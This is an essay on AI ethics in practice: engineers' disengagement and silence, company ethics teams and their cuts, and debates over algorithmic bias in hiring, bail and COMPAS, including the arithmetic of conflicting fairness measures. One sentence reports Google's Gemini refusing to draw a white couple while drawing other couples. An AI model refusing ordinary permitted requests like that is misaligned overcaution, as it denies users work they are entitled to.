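Better data do help. When the PULSE team trained on a more diverse set of faces, the program's accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. LeCun proposed a similar remedy: showing the network every category of person equally often during training. But as one participant replied, deciding how often a network sees each category is also an algorithmic choice.

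The belief leads people to dismiss ethical concerns when they treat data as someone else's responsibility. Zajko observes that developers can deflect responsibility by blaming biased data, which places the fault outside AI and therefore outside their work. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist who joined the argument, said that if an algorithm's designers don't examine their own assumptions, the engineers who use it later will find it harder to understand what they are deciding.

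### "Social questions are not technical work"

Engineers may learn to separate social questions from technical ones before their first job. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed engineering students at four American colleges to see how their concern for public welfare changed. The sample included more than 300 students from a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and an engineering-only college, according to *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The students answered questions every year for four years and again 18 months after graduation.

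Cech measured how much students cared about professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness, and found that they cared less when they left college than when they arrived. They also saw ethics, social issues and policy as less central to their programmes than mathematics, science and other technical matters. The students' beliefs varied little from one college to another, although Cech had expected the colleges' different missions to produce different results.

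Cech traces this "culture of disengagement" to three ideas. The first is that engineering should stay out of politics. The second is that technical tasks are separate from social ones and more valuable. The third is meritocracy, the belief that people succeed through talent, training and effort and fail for lack of them. A student who holds all three has little reason to ask whether a hiring model is unfair, because the question seems political and social rather than technical, and the applicants the model rejects presumably failed on merit.

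The study has limits as evidence about AI. Its students had graduated by 2012, before most of the public argument over biased AI. It followed only engineering students, and students of other subjects may also have lost interest in public welfare during those years. *Disengaging or Disappearing*, a later study, raises the possibility that the most socially motivated students leave engineering, which would lower average concern even if nobody changed their mind. Following the same students over time guards against this only if each student's later answers are compared with their own earlier ones. Whether students lost interest or left, the profession would have fewer people who think public welfare is part of the job.

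### "Somebody else decides"

Even people who think ethics belongs in their work may feel that the important decisions are made elsewhere. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia. The interviewees saw themselves as working between powerful organisations that set a project's terms, users who do what they like with the product, and systems that keep changing beyond their makers' control. They accepted some responsibility but saw it as constrained.

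Everyone involved in PULSE could truthfully say that somebody earlier had caused the problem or that somebody later could have fixed it. Nvidia researchers collected the photographs and trained StyleGAN on them, the Duke team built PULSE on StyleGAN, and a stranger put it into a demonstration that anyone could run. If a company had then sold it to the police, LeCun's distinction would have made the company's engineers the ones who most needed to be careful.

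Developers' sense of responsibility matters a great deal in health care, where Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023), in *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, see regulation coming to rely heavily on developers to regulate themselves. They interviewed 40 American developers of predictive models for health care, whose responses varied widely. Seventy percent said something that showed moral engagement, but mostly they showed awareness that a moral issue existed. Only some accepted responsibility for it or described something they could do. The researchers also identified eight kinds of moral disengagement, meaning ways of playing down possible harms or placing the duty to prevent them on others.

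Sixty-one interviews cannot establish how many developers think this way, but they do show that developers can know about a harm without feeling responsible for it. Telling them about that harm again may therefore change little. Some interviewees were surely right that they had little influence, and an engineer who cannot delay a launch does have less responsibility than a manager who can. But an engineer may also describe a decision as somebody else's because objecting would be risky, and an interviewer may not be able to tell this from a real lack of influence.

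### What influential papers reward

Researchers also have reason to leave ethics out because their most admired papers do. Birhane and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and marked every sentence that presented a quality as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

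The team also checked the papers for mentions of possible harms. Ninety-eight had none, including some about identifying people in images, swapping faces or generating video. One paper mentioned the possibility of harm, and one discussed it.

An author may have thought hard about surveillance and still left it out of a short conference paper, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how many authors dismissed the subject. It is better evidence about incentives, because authors write these papers to persuade reviewers from their own field, and evidently few believed a paragraph on harms would help. The sample is also small, deliberately limited to famous papers, and older than NeurIPS's 2020 rule requiring authors to describe their work's broader impact.

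Later studies cover far more papers, though none repeats the original exactly. The closest on harms is *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023), which reviewed 884 papers on systems that generate speech and music. Of these, 65% mentioned a possible benefit and fewer than 10% discussed any negative effect, although fraud and deepfakes are obvious risks of imitating a voice.

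*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the search for values to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision papers again stressed performance, generalization and novelty. The team detected values with word lists, and Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches favour obvious values and miss subtler ones. Abstracts also leave less room for ethics than full papers. The study is therefore better evidence for the original ranking of technical values than for the absence of ethics.

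*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) shows that technical researchers do take up social questions, though less often than teams that include other disciplines. Among about 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024, 12% had a societal research question. The figure was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. Yet the technical teams' share of all sentences about societal matters rose from 49.0% to 71.2%, while overall attention to these matters showed no clear trend. "Societal" here includes using AI to detect hate speech or improve health care, so a paper can qualify without considering what its own method might do wrong.

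Research on AI safety has grown quickly at the same conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. That gap comes partly from the definitions, because Silva counted a paper as ethics when its main subject was harm to people. The more informative finding is that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. A researcher can now build a career on safety and, as in the rest of machine learning, present a benchmark score as the result.

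Authors can also treat questions about harm as a formality when a conference requires them to answer. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) describes some replies that say only that the work contains no risks.

### Benefits that nobody has to defend

Many papers promise benefits without mentioning harms. In the sample that Birhane and colleagues read, 32 papers mentioned a social need that the research might serve, but only four of them explained rigorously how it would do so.

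Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, call such promises "social claims". A paper might describe face recognition as convenient, or as close to human performance, and support this with a benchmark score. Kou and colleagues contrast such claims with the case of Robert Williams, an American whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error. Nobody asked the researchers to show that a good score would mean reliable identification in police work, or went back to them when it didn't. Later authors can cite the earlier promise as if it were established.

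Kou and colleagues use the phrase "dead zone of accountability" for parts of a field's methods and customs that resist scrutiny in this way. One belief that helps shield them is that a machine-learning scientist's job is to build models that generalise, and that defending social claims falls outside it. People who accept this often add that scientists have no training in social and political matters. But the same lack of training would also leave them unqualified to promise social benefits. Applied consistently, the belief would keep both harms and benefits out of the paper, but Barnett's figures suggest that authors apply it mainly to harms.

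Their paper argues the point without measuring how often such claims fail, and it acknowledges exceptions. The Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence Conference has focused on deployed systems with measurable benefits for more than thirty years, so researchers in the field know how to ask for this evidence.

### Ethical judgements under other names

Some practitioners think it is unfair to say that technical people set ethics aside. *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* draws on interviews with data scientists and reports that many of them answer "this is not my area" when asked about ethics. The same people make ethical decisions every day, but they call them trade-offs or simply good work. They decide whether a dataset leaves out part of the population, what error rate they could defend, and whether to give up some accuracy for a model they can explain.

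One interviewee had to decide whether to give his model data on people's gender. Including it would let him check the model for gender bias, while leaving it out would let him say that gender had played no part. Both options involve ethics, and he had evidently thought about each.

The interviewees often sympathized with the critics' aims, but complained that the critics made faulty technical claims and recommendations too vague to act on. They also felt that the critics talked at them. One said he did not respond because social scientists learn to debate and are rewarded for public criticism, while his own colleagues did not consider public criticism productive.

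If these interviews are typical, a survey or keyword search for the word "ethics" will count some careful people as indifferent. An advocate might learn more by asking a data scientist how they chose an acceptable error rate. That question can also reveal oversights, because someone may have chosen the overall rate carefully but never calculated it separately for women and men. *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* reports that practitioners rely on informal networks for help with such problems, and often find them frustratingly inadequate.

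## Why do people who share the concerns stay silent?

A software consultant was working on a program that helped decide which properties could get certain kinds of insurance. The client wanted it to round down each property's GPS coordinates, which he realised would wrongly deny some people cover. Having lost belongings in a flood himself, he suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary, so that somebody could check them. The client said she didn't care. His manager scolded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit. In later jobs he tried not to get too involved, so that he could leave more easily if asked to do something unethical, and a new colleague could easily have thought he didn't care.

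His story comes from *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 115 survey responses from software engineers in 2022 and interviews with 21 of them. The researchers asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and left "ethical" undefined. They recruited through Twitter, programming message boards, the blog of the programmers' site Stack Overflow and a developer meetup. The engineers worked on many kinds of software, though most of the interviewees were building "smart" machines. People with no concerns had little reason to reply, so the sample cannot show how common such experiences are, but it is much better evidence of how a concern turns into silence.

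### Why wider concerns are harder to resolve

Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns by how much of an organisation's work they called into question. The narrowest were about bugs. One engineer noticed a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes, after several serious accidents had made everyone anxious. The company investigated at once and found a data-entry error, and fixing it benefited both the public and the company.

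Concerns about a feature are harder to resolve because somebody asked for it. The insurance case was one example. Another involved an engineer whose boss wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed turning off tracking whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

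Other engineers objected to a whole product. A consultant for a high-interest lender had to build a model to find customers likely to take on more debt than they could sustain. Better code would not have helped, since a more accurate model would only have found more of these customers.

The broadest concerns were about the organisation's purpose. An engineer at a payday lender had no objection to his own work on preventing fraud, but he objected to payday lending itself. He said that raising this would mean asking the founders to close the business or lose him, and that they would answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

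With each step the company has more to lose by agreeing, and the engineer has fewer options short of leaving. A person with a very broad objection may therefore say the least in a meeting about error rates, because nothing on the agenda relates to it. Complaints are a poor guide to opinion in a company because people file many about bugs and few about the business.

### Money, visas and friendly bosses

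When the researchers asked what had made it harder to act, one respondent wrote only "Money." Others mentioned their families and high prices. The people who did act often had other financial support, such as savings or parents who had promised to help. One had received a life insurance payment after his father died and no longer needed his salary.

Immigration status can matter as much. One interviewee said that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas who lose their jobs must find new ones very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever work is available. Two engineers with the same opinion of a product can therefore behave differently because only one is a citizen. Some interviewees also feared for their reputations. A director told one, who worked in international aid, that their contract ruled out firing them but that their career in that small sector was pretty much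 over.

Hostile managers discouraged people from objecting, but some respondents also found it harder to object when their boss was friendly. One interviewee said that working remotely had helped because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. So a pleasant office is weak evidence that people feel free to object.

Some people act on a concern but hide the reason. A machine-learning researcher feared that software for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He told his managers the team was too short-staffed for that project and persuaded them to build a simpler tool instead, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Another engineer, told to write a program that would get around spam filters, deliberately wrote a bad one. Their managers would have attributed these outcomes to short staffing and poor programming.

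### How many go along, and how many speak up

Two larger surveys give rough numbers, though neither is representative. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area. The developers were asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter.

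In the same survey, 78% agreed that the creators of technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties. If everyone answered both questions, at least 52% must have agreed with that statement and also been willing to build the feature. So most of those willing to build it accepted that technology in general can do unintended harm.

It is less clear whether they were silent dissenters. Miklian and Hoelscher guess that people comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty or the belief that somebody else would do the work anyway. The situation was hypothetical, and some developers may have thought a security feature acceptable even if someone could misuse it. The 74% also seems to include both people who would protest first and people who wouldn't, since one possible answer was to do it "without significant objection". More than half of those at social media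 and advertising technology firms chose that answer.

Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, gave IT Brew two more explanations: developers fear they won't find another job, and some earn so much that they ignore the problems. It is fair to expect more of an engineer who could afford to leave but likes the salary than of one who would lose a visa, because the first has more power.

The other survey suggests that complete silence is less common than the stories imply. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 123 who said their employer's software had ethical issues, only 19% said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. Lack of influence was somewhat more common in this sample. 25% said they rarely or never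 had the ability to intervene, and 27% of those who answered a question about results said their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

People who spoke up more often also reported more influence. Olson and colleagues think that people who are ignored may learn to stop talking. Influential people may also speak up more because they expect a result.

Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than White ones to say that their views had changed the product. This is surprising if people from marginalised groups have the most to lose by speaking up. But the two largest groups in the sample were White men from the Global North (62 people) and Black women from the Global South (61), so the survey cannot separate the effects of gender, race and country. Seventy-two respondents were South African, and Olson and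 colleagues suggest, without testing it, that companies there consult their employees more widely, in keeping with the communal philosophy of Ubuntu. If they are right, some of the silence elsewhere comes from how companies make decisions, which companies could change.

### Commitments that don't reach the product

Even people whose job is to raise ethical concerns may be unable to do much about them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them mainly with people who did or had done this work at technology companies. The team contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to be interviewed because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

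Ali and colleagues describe what they found as decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations. It means that an organisation's official policies don't match its daily work or don't produce the intended results. A school principal may announce a reform, for instance, without being in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Or people may follow the policy to no effect, as when every team completes a fairness review and every product launches unchanged. Decoupling differs from ethics washing, where a company adopts principles for its reputation. Executives can sincerely believe in a principle and still set deadlines that leave no time for it.

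Most product teams the ethics workers dealt with were friendly. Trouble usually began when a recommendation might delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they often asked for advice only after a model had been trained, when any change meant delay. Olson and colleagues found some support for this outside AI ethics teams. Of 22 respondents whose teams put release deadlines first, 14 said that this interfered with ethical considerations.

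Performance targets were another obstacle. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw strong enough evidence of this. His team also had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers depend on personal relationships because they have little formal authority, so they can lose the people who were willing to help whenever the company reorganises.

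In the interviews, a director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues separately wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

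These numbers are small, and only four of the 25 interviews were with machine-learning staff outside responsible AI, so the product teams' reasons for refusing recommendations are mostly missing. Some of those refusals may have been justified. But the interviews explain how a company can employ ethics specialists and publish principles, yet still leave a worried engineer with nobody to turn to who can delay a launch.

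### Gebru's departure and the cuts that followed

Many of the interviewees cited what happened to Timnit Gebru as proof of the risk. In late 2020, a few months after her argument with Yann LeCun about PULSE, Google managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. The paper discussed the models' environmental impact and the biases they learn from their training text. Google said it ignored relevant research. Gebru asked Google to explain the decision and said that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says the company fired her.

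Many colleagues protested Gebru's departure. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethical AI team with her, saying Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules. Whatever Google's reasons, other employees could see that Gebru had lost her job in a dispute over a paper about AI's harms, even though she was a prominent researcher.

Ali and colleagues argue that people from marginalised groups carry more of this risk. One interviewee, a Black woman, said that those most invested in the work often belong to such groups, and that experiencing discrimination makes the work feel different. A White man, called Dave in the study, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to find a serious fault close to a launch one day and have to become a whistleblower without protection.

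Several companies have since cut or broken up teams that worked on ethics or safety:

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter | Laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Laid off its ethics and society team, but kept its Office of Responsible AI |
| November 2023 | Meta | Broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to generative AI |
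| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and reassigned the members |

When a company cuts an ethics or safety team, members who move to other groups lose the colleagues who shared their purpose, and an engineer elsewhere in the company may no longer know whom to tell about a concern. The cut doesn't prove that the company has stopped caring. Twitter cut its team while dismissing about half its workforce, and companies that disband a central team often say its members will have more influence inside product groups, which could be true. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, complained publicly when he resigned that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

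### Allies, legal protection and joint action

The easiest remedy is to find allies. Dave used to ask who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another ethics worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues searched the company directory for people with similar interests and started reading and discussion groups. These methods can work without anyone's permission, but they work best on concerns that fit the company's interests. They would have done little for the engineer at the payday lender.

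An employer can also let people decline certain work. One respondent's company had a rule that anyone could opt out of software projects with military uses. Employees who object can then avoid the work without a confrontation, but the project continues with somebody else.

Whistleblower protection is for cases where internal objections have failed. General laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the practices that worry engineers are legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by forbidding developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths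 or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. An engineer who finds that a hiring model rejects qualified women would have to rely on other laws.

When employees act together, it is harder for their employer to single anyone out. In 2018 Google's employees protested against an AI contract with the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. By contrast, Palantir kept its contract with the American immigration authorities even though, according to its chief executive, Alex Karp, some of his favourite employees had left over it. Two cases are too few to show which tactic works better, but managers can usually replace a few people more easily than a large part of the staff. Even so, only two participants in the study by Widder and colleagues mentioned unions, and one who had tried to organise his colleagues had done so alone.

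A reasonable objection to giving AI developers more power is that their values and political outlook differ significantly from those of the wider public, as Selling and Strimling (2026) find in *Shaping AI from within*. Protecting employees who report a danger is easier to justify than letting them decide what everyone else may use.

### What 1,171 signatures can show

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a government-commissioned report which claimed that workers at some leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies had put their names to *Pacing the Frontier*.

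The statement's signers ask for ways to control the pace of automated AI research and say that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that the others know it. A worried engineer who thinks they are alone has good reason to keep quiet, and a long list of colleagues' names removes that reason.

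The list includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which shows that this concern is respectable inside several rival companies. It is much weaker evidence that employees there can safely disagree with their employers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, both signed. Signing alongside them takes less courage than opposing a launch they have approved, and some people may have felt pressure to sign. The signatories were also asking something of the government, not of any particular employer.

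The signers also don't necessarily agree on what should happen next. Someone can want the tools for slowing down to exist without wanting to use them yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow a "deadly race", whereas Schulman referred only to a possible need to do so. To find out what share of employees agree with the text, researchers would have to show it to a random sample at each company and promise anonymity. Comparing those answers with the public list would also show how many people agree but did not sign.

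The statement is only about pace, so an employee of the same companies who worries mainly about discrimination or surveillance could have signed it without telling anyone about that worry.

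## When is scepticism about AI ethics justified?

Some people openly reject warnings about AI. Their main arguments are that algorithms cannot be biased, that people are worse, that fairness has no single meaning, that AI ethicists misjudged what AI can do, and that the field is vague or moralising. All five contain some truth, but sceptics often claim to have refuted a concern completely when they have only shown that it applies to fewer cases or calls for a different response.

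### "Algorithms cannot be biased"

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, argued against "debiasing" algorithms in a Spectator article, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). He says a machine-learning algorithm is a mathematical formula with no knowledge of race, gender or social class, so it cannot be racist or sexist "any more than the formula y = a x + b can." In his view, debiasing an algorithm means adding a bias towards some group, which makes the algorithm worse at its job. For example, a credit-scoring program might turn down more qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of women and men.

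Domingos grants that data and data scientists can be biased. This is a large concession, because employers and banks never use a formula without data. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, that if x is biased, a x + b will be biased too. Suppose x is a supervisor's rating, and supervisors rate women five points too low. A man and a woman who are equally good at their jobs get 70 and 65. If a is 2 and b is 10, the formula gives him 150 and her 140, which doubles the gap even though the formula contains nothing about gender.

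Adding five points to the women's ratings would fix this. The program would then treat women and men differently, as Domingos complains, but its results would be more accurate. Gelman still thinks Domingos is half right, because people rarely know how large a bias is and a correction can make things worse. If supervisors had underrated women by only two points, the five-point correction would put a woman six points ahead of an equally good man.

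In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) point out that if algorithms cannot be biased, then people cannot be either, which is absurd. This follows because Domingos has also argued that the human brain runs a general learning algorithm. Bridewell and colleagues suggest a more modest claim, that a general learning algorithm has no social bias before anyone trains it on data. That may be true, but the systems people worry about have already been trained.

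Leaving race out of the data does not guarantee equal results either. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million real job applications that went through pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. The company tried to remove bias from every model. American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics passed this test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers checked each job separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. The study did not measure how well the games predict good work, so it does not show that the rejected applicants were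 equally suitable.

Domingos has a stronger case against particular remedies, such as banning every variable that correlates with race or gender. In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research on algorithms in criminal courts and report that tools that ignore gender can overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Engineers can also overcorrect. The Spectator Australia reports that Google's Gemini would make a picture of a Black or Asian couple but refused to make one of a white couple. Even so, reducing bias can make a system work better, as it would have for the hospital algorithm.

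Domingos's argument therefore affects only how engineers should correct bias. It is a good reason to find out where a bias comes from and to test corrections, but not a reason to assume that a system is unbiased.

### Bail judges and the human baseline

Many defenders of algorithms accept that the systems are biased but argue that human decision-makers are worse. If so, people who oppose an algorithm because of its bias may be protecting a more biased process. The best-known evidence comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of American bail decisions. The judges in the study decided which defendants to release before trial, and the law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again.

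This comparison is difficult because researchers can see whether a released defendant missed a court date, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Because the court assigned cases to judges at random, Kleinberg and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes from the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released but strict judges would have jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

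In their simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi highlight the study's finding that judges released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk.

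Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who had an algorithm's advice and could override it. When they did, 90% performed worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. But the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's mental health.

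Results vary by court and tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. A judge saw the score in only some cases. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following its recommendations automatically would have led to worse decisions, partly because the tool would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

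In Utah, the judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 52.7% of the cases judges decided without seeing the score, they set cash bail when the tool would have recommended release. Each place has its own rules for turning scores into recommendations, so the same tool can be too harsh in one county and more lenient than the judges in another.

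A similar dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. A 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid found that people with no legal training predicted reoffending as accurately as the algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got almost the same result when they repeated the experiment, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. People did especially badly when nobody told them after each answer whether they were right, which is closer to a judge's situation.

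Even a tool that predicts well may not lead to better decisions. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of rearrest if a judge releases them without bail. Cash bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 10% and leave the second's unchanged. Both would get the same ordinary risk score, although bail would help with only one. Imai and colleagues propose scores that take this difference into account.

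Judges may also respond to the same risk score differently depending on who the defendant is. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants. When the description included a risk score, the probability of jail fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. Comparing a judge's decisions with an algorithm's would miss this effect, because it appears only when the judge sees the score.

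Critics also reply that a biased program can do more damage than a biased person because it makes so many decisions. A recruiter's prejudice affects one employer, and rejected applicants can try elsewhere. If ten employers each rejected 42% of applicants independently, about one in 6,000 people who applied to all ten would be rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, the software recommended rejecting one in 25 for all ten.

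Some of those people may have been weaker candidates. The researchers also analysed data from an earlier experiment, in which 83,000 invented applications were sent to 108 large companies, and found no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. This suggests that human employers disagree more, but the invented applicants had similar qualifications, so employers had less reason to agree. According to a simulation, every pymetrics applicant would have got at least one recommendation by applying to every position.

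Language models could make repeated rejection more common. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten recent models on invented job applicants, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Post-training made the models better at judging skills and qualifications, so they agreed more often partly for good reasons. But it also made them 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants.

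The replies about secrecy and appeals are less decisive. According to *Psychological AI*, American courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, although it uses over 130 variables that its maker does not disclose. The Public Safety Assessment, by contrast, uses nine published factors. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) acknowledges that human decisions can be opaque too, but notes that institutions have developed written criteria, training and panels to deal with this. Those protections are sometimes missing. Utah's judges made their first bail decisions from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Software also has one advantage, since researchers could run every pymetrics model on every applicant, which would be impossible with human recruiters.

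If a fair comparison shows that an algorithm does better than people, that can be a good reason to reject a demand to keep it out of a particular court or company. Bias is still a concern, as it was in the hiring case, because developers can fix a system even if it already does better than people. The argument therefore affects only the choice of remedy, and only where someone has made the comparison.

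### Why fairness measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk label as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that people with a high-risk label were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that, in this population, Northpointe's finding made some imbalance in errors unavoidable.

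Her argument uses four quantities, each of which can differ between groups:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

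Out of a whole group, the tool correctly labels a share p × (1 − FNR) as high risk. For every correct high-risk label, it gives (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.8, for example, there is one wrong label for every four correct ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the share of the whole group with a wrong high-risk label. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

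FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two parts of the formula are equal, so any difference in base rates must produce a difference in false positive rates. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
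| Correct high-risk labels | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B. Yet the label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

The designers could equalise the false positive rates, but only by making another measure worse. If they lowered group A's rate to 5% and kept the same PPV, the tool would miss 80% of group A's reoffenders. If they raised group B's rate to 20% and still caught 80% of its reoffenders, the tool would give group B 160 wrong high-risk labels and 160 correct ones, so a high-risk label would be right only half the time in group B, compared with 80% of the time in group A.

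In the COMPAS data, the recorded base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so p/(1 − p) is about 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. With equal PPVs and FNRs, the false positive rate would therefore have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual ratio was larger, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

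When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can equalise every common measure of fairness across them. An unequal false positive rate is therefore not enough to show that a tool's designers were prejudiced or careless, and a critic who demands equality on every measure is asking for something impossible.

The formula allows for a smaller gap. If a better tool raised the PPV in the example from 0.8 to 0.9, the false positive rates would fall to 8.9% and 2.2%, and the gap between them would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 7. Chouldechova also found that allowing even small differences in PPV between groups gives designers many more combinations of error rates to choose from.

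The formula also does not prove that the base rates are correct. COMPAS studies use records of new offences, which miss the many offenders the police never identify. In 2015 American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other, the records will show base rates of 30% and 20%. A tool that matches those records perfectly will treat the groups differently even though they reoffend at the same rate.

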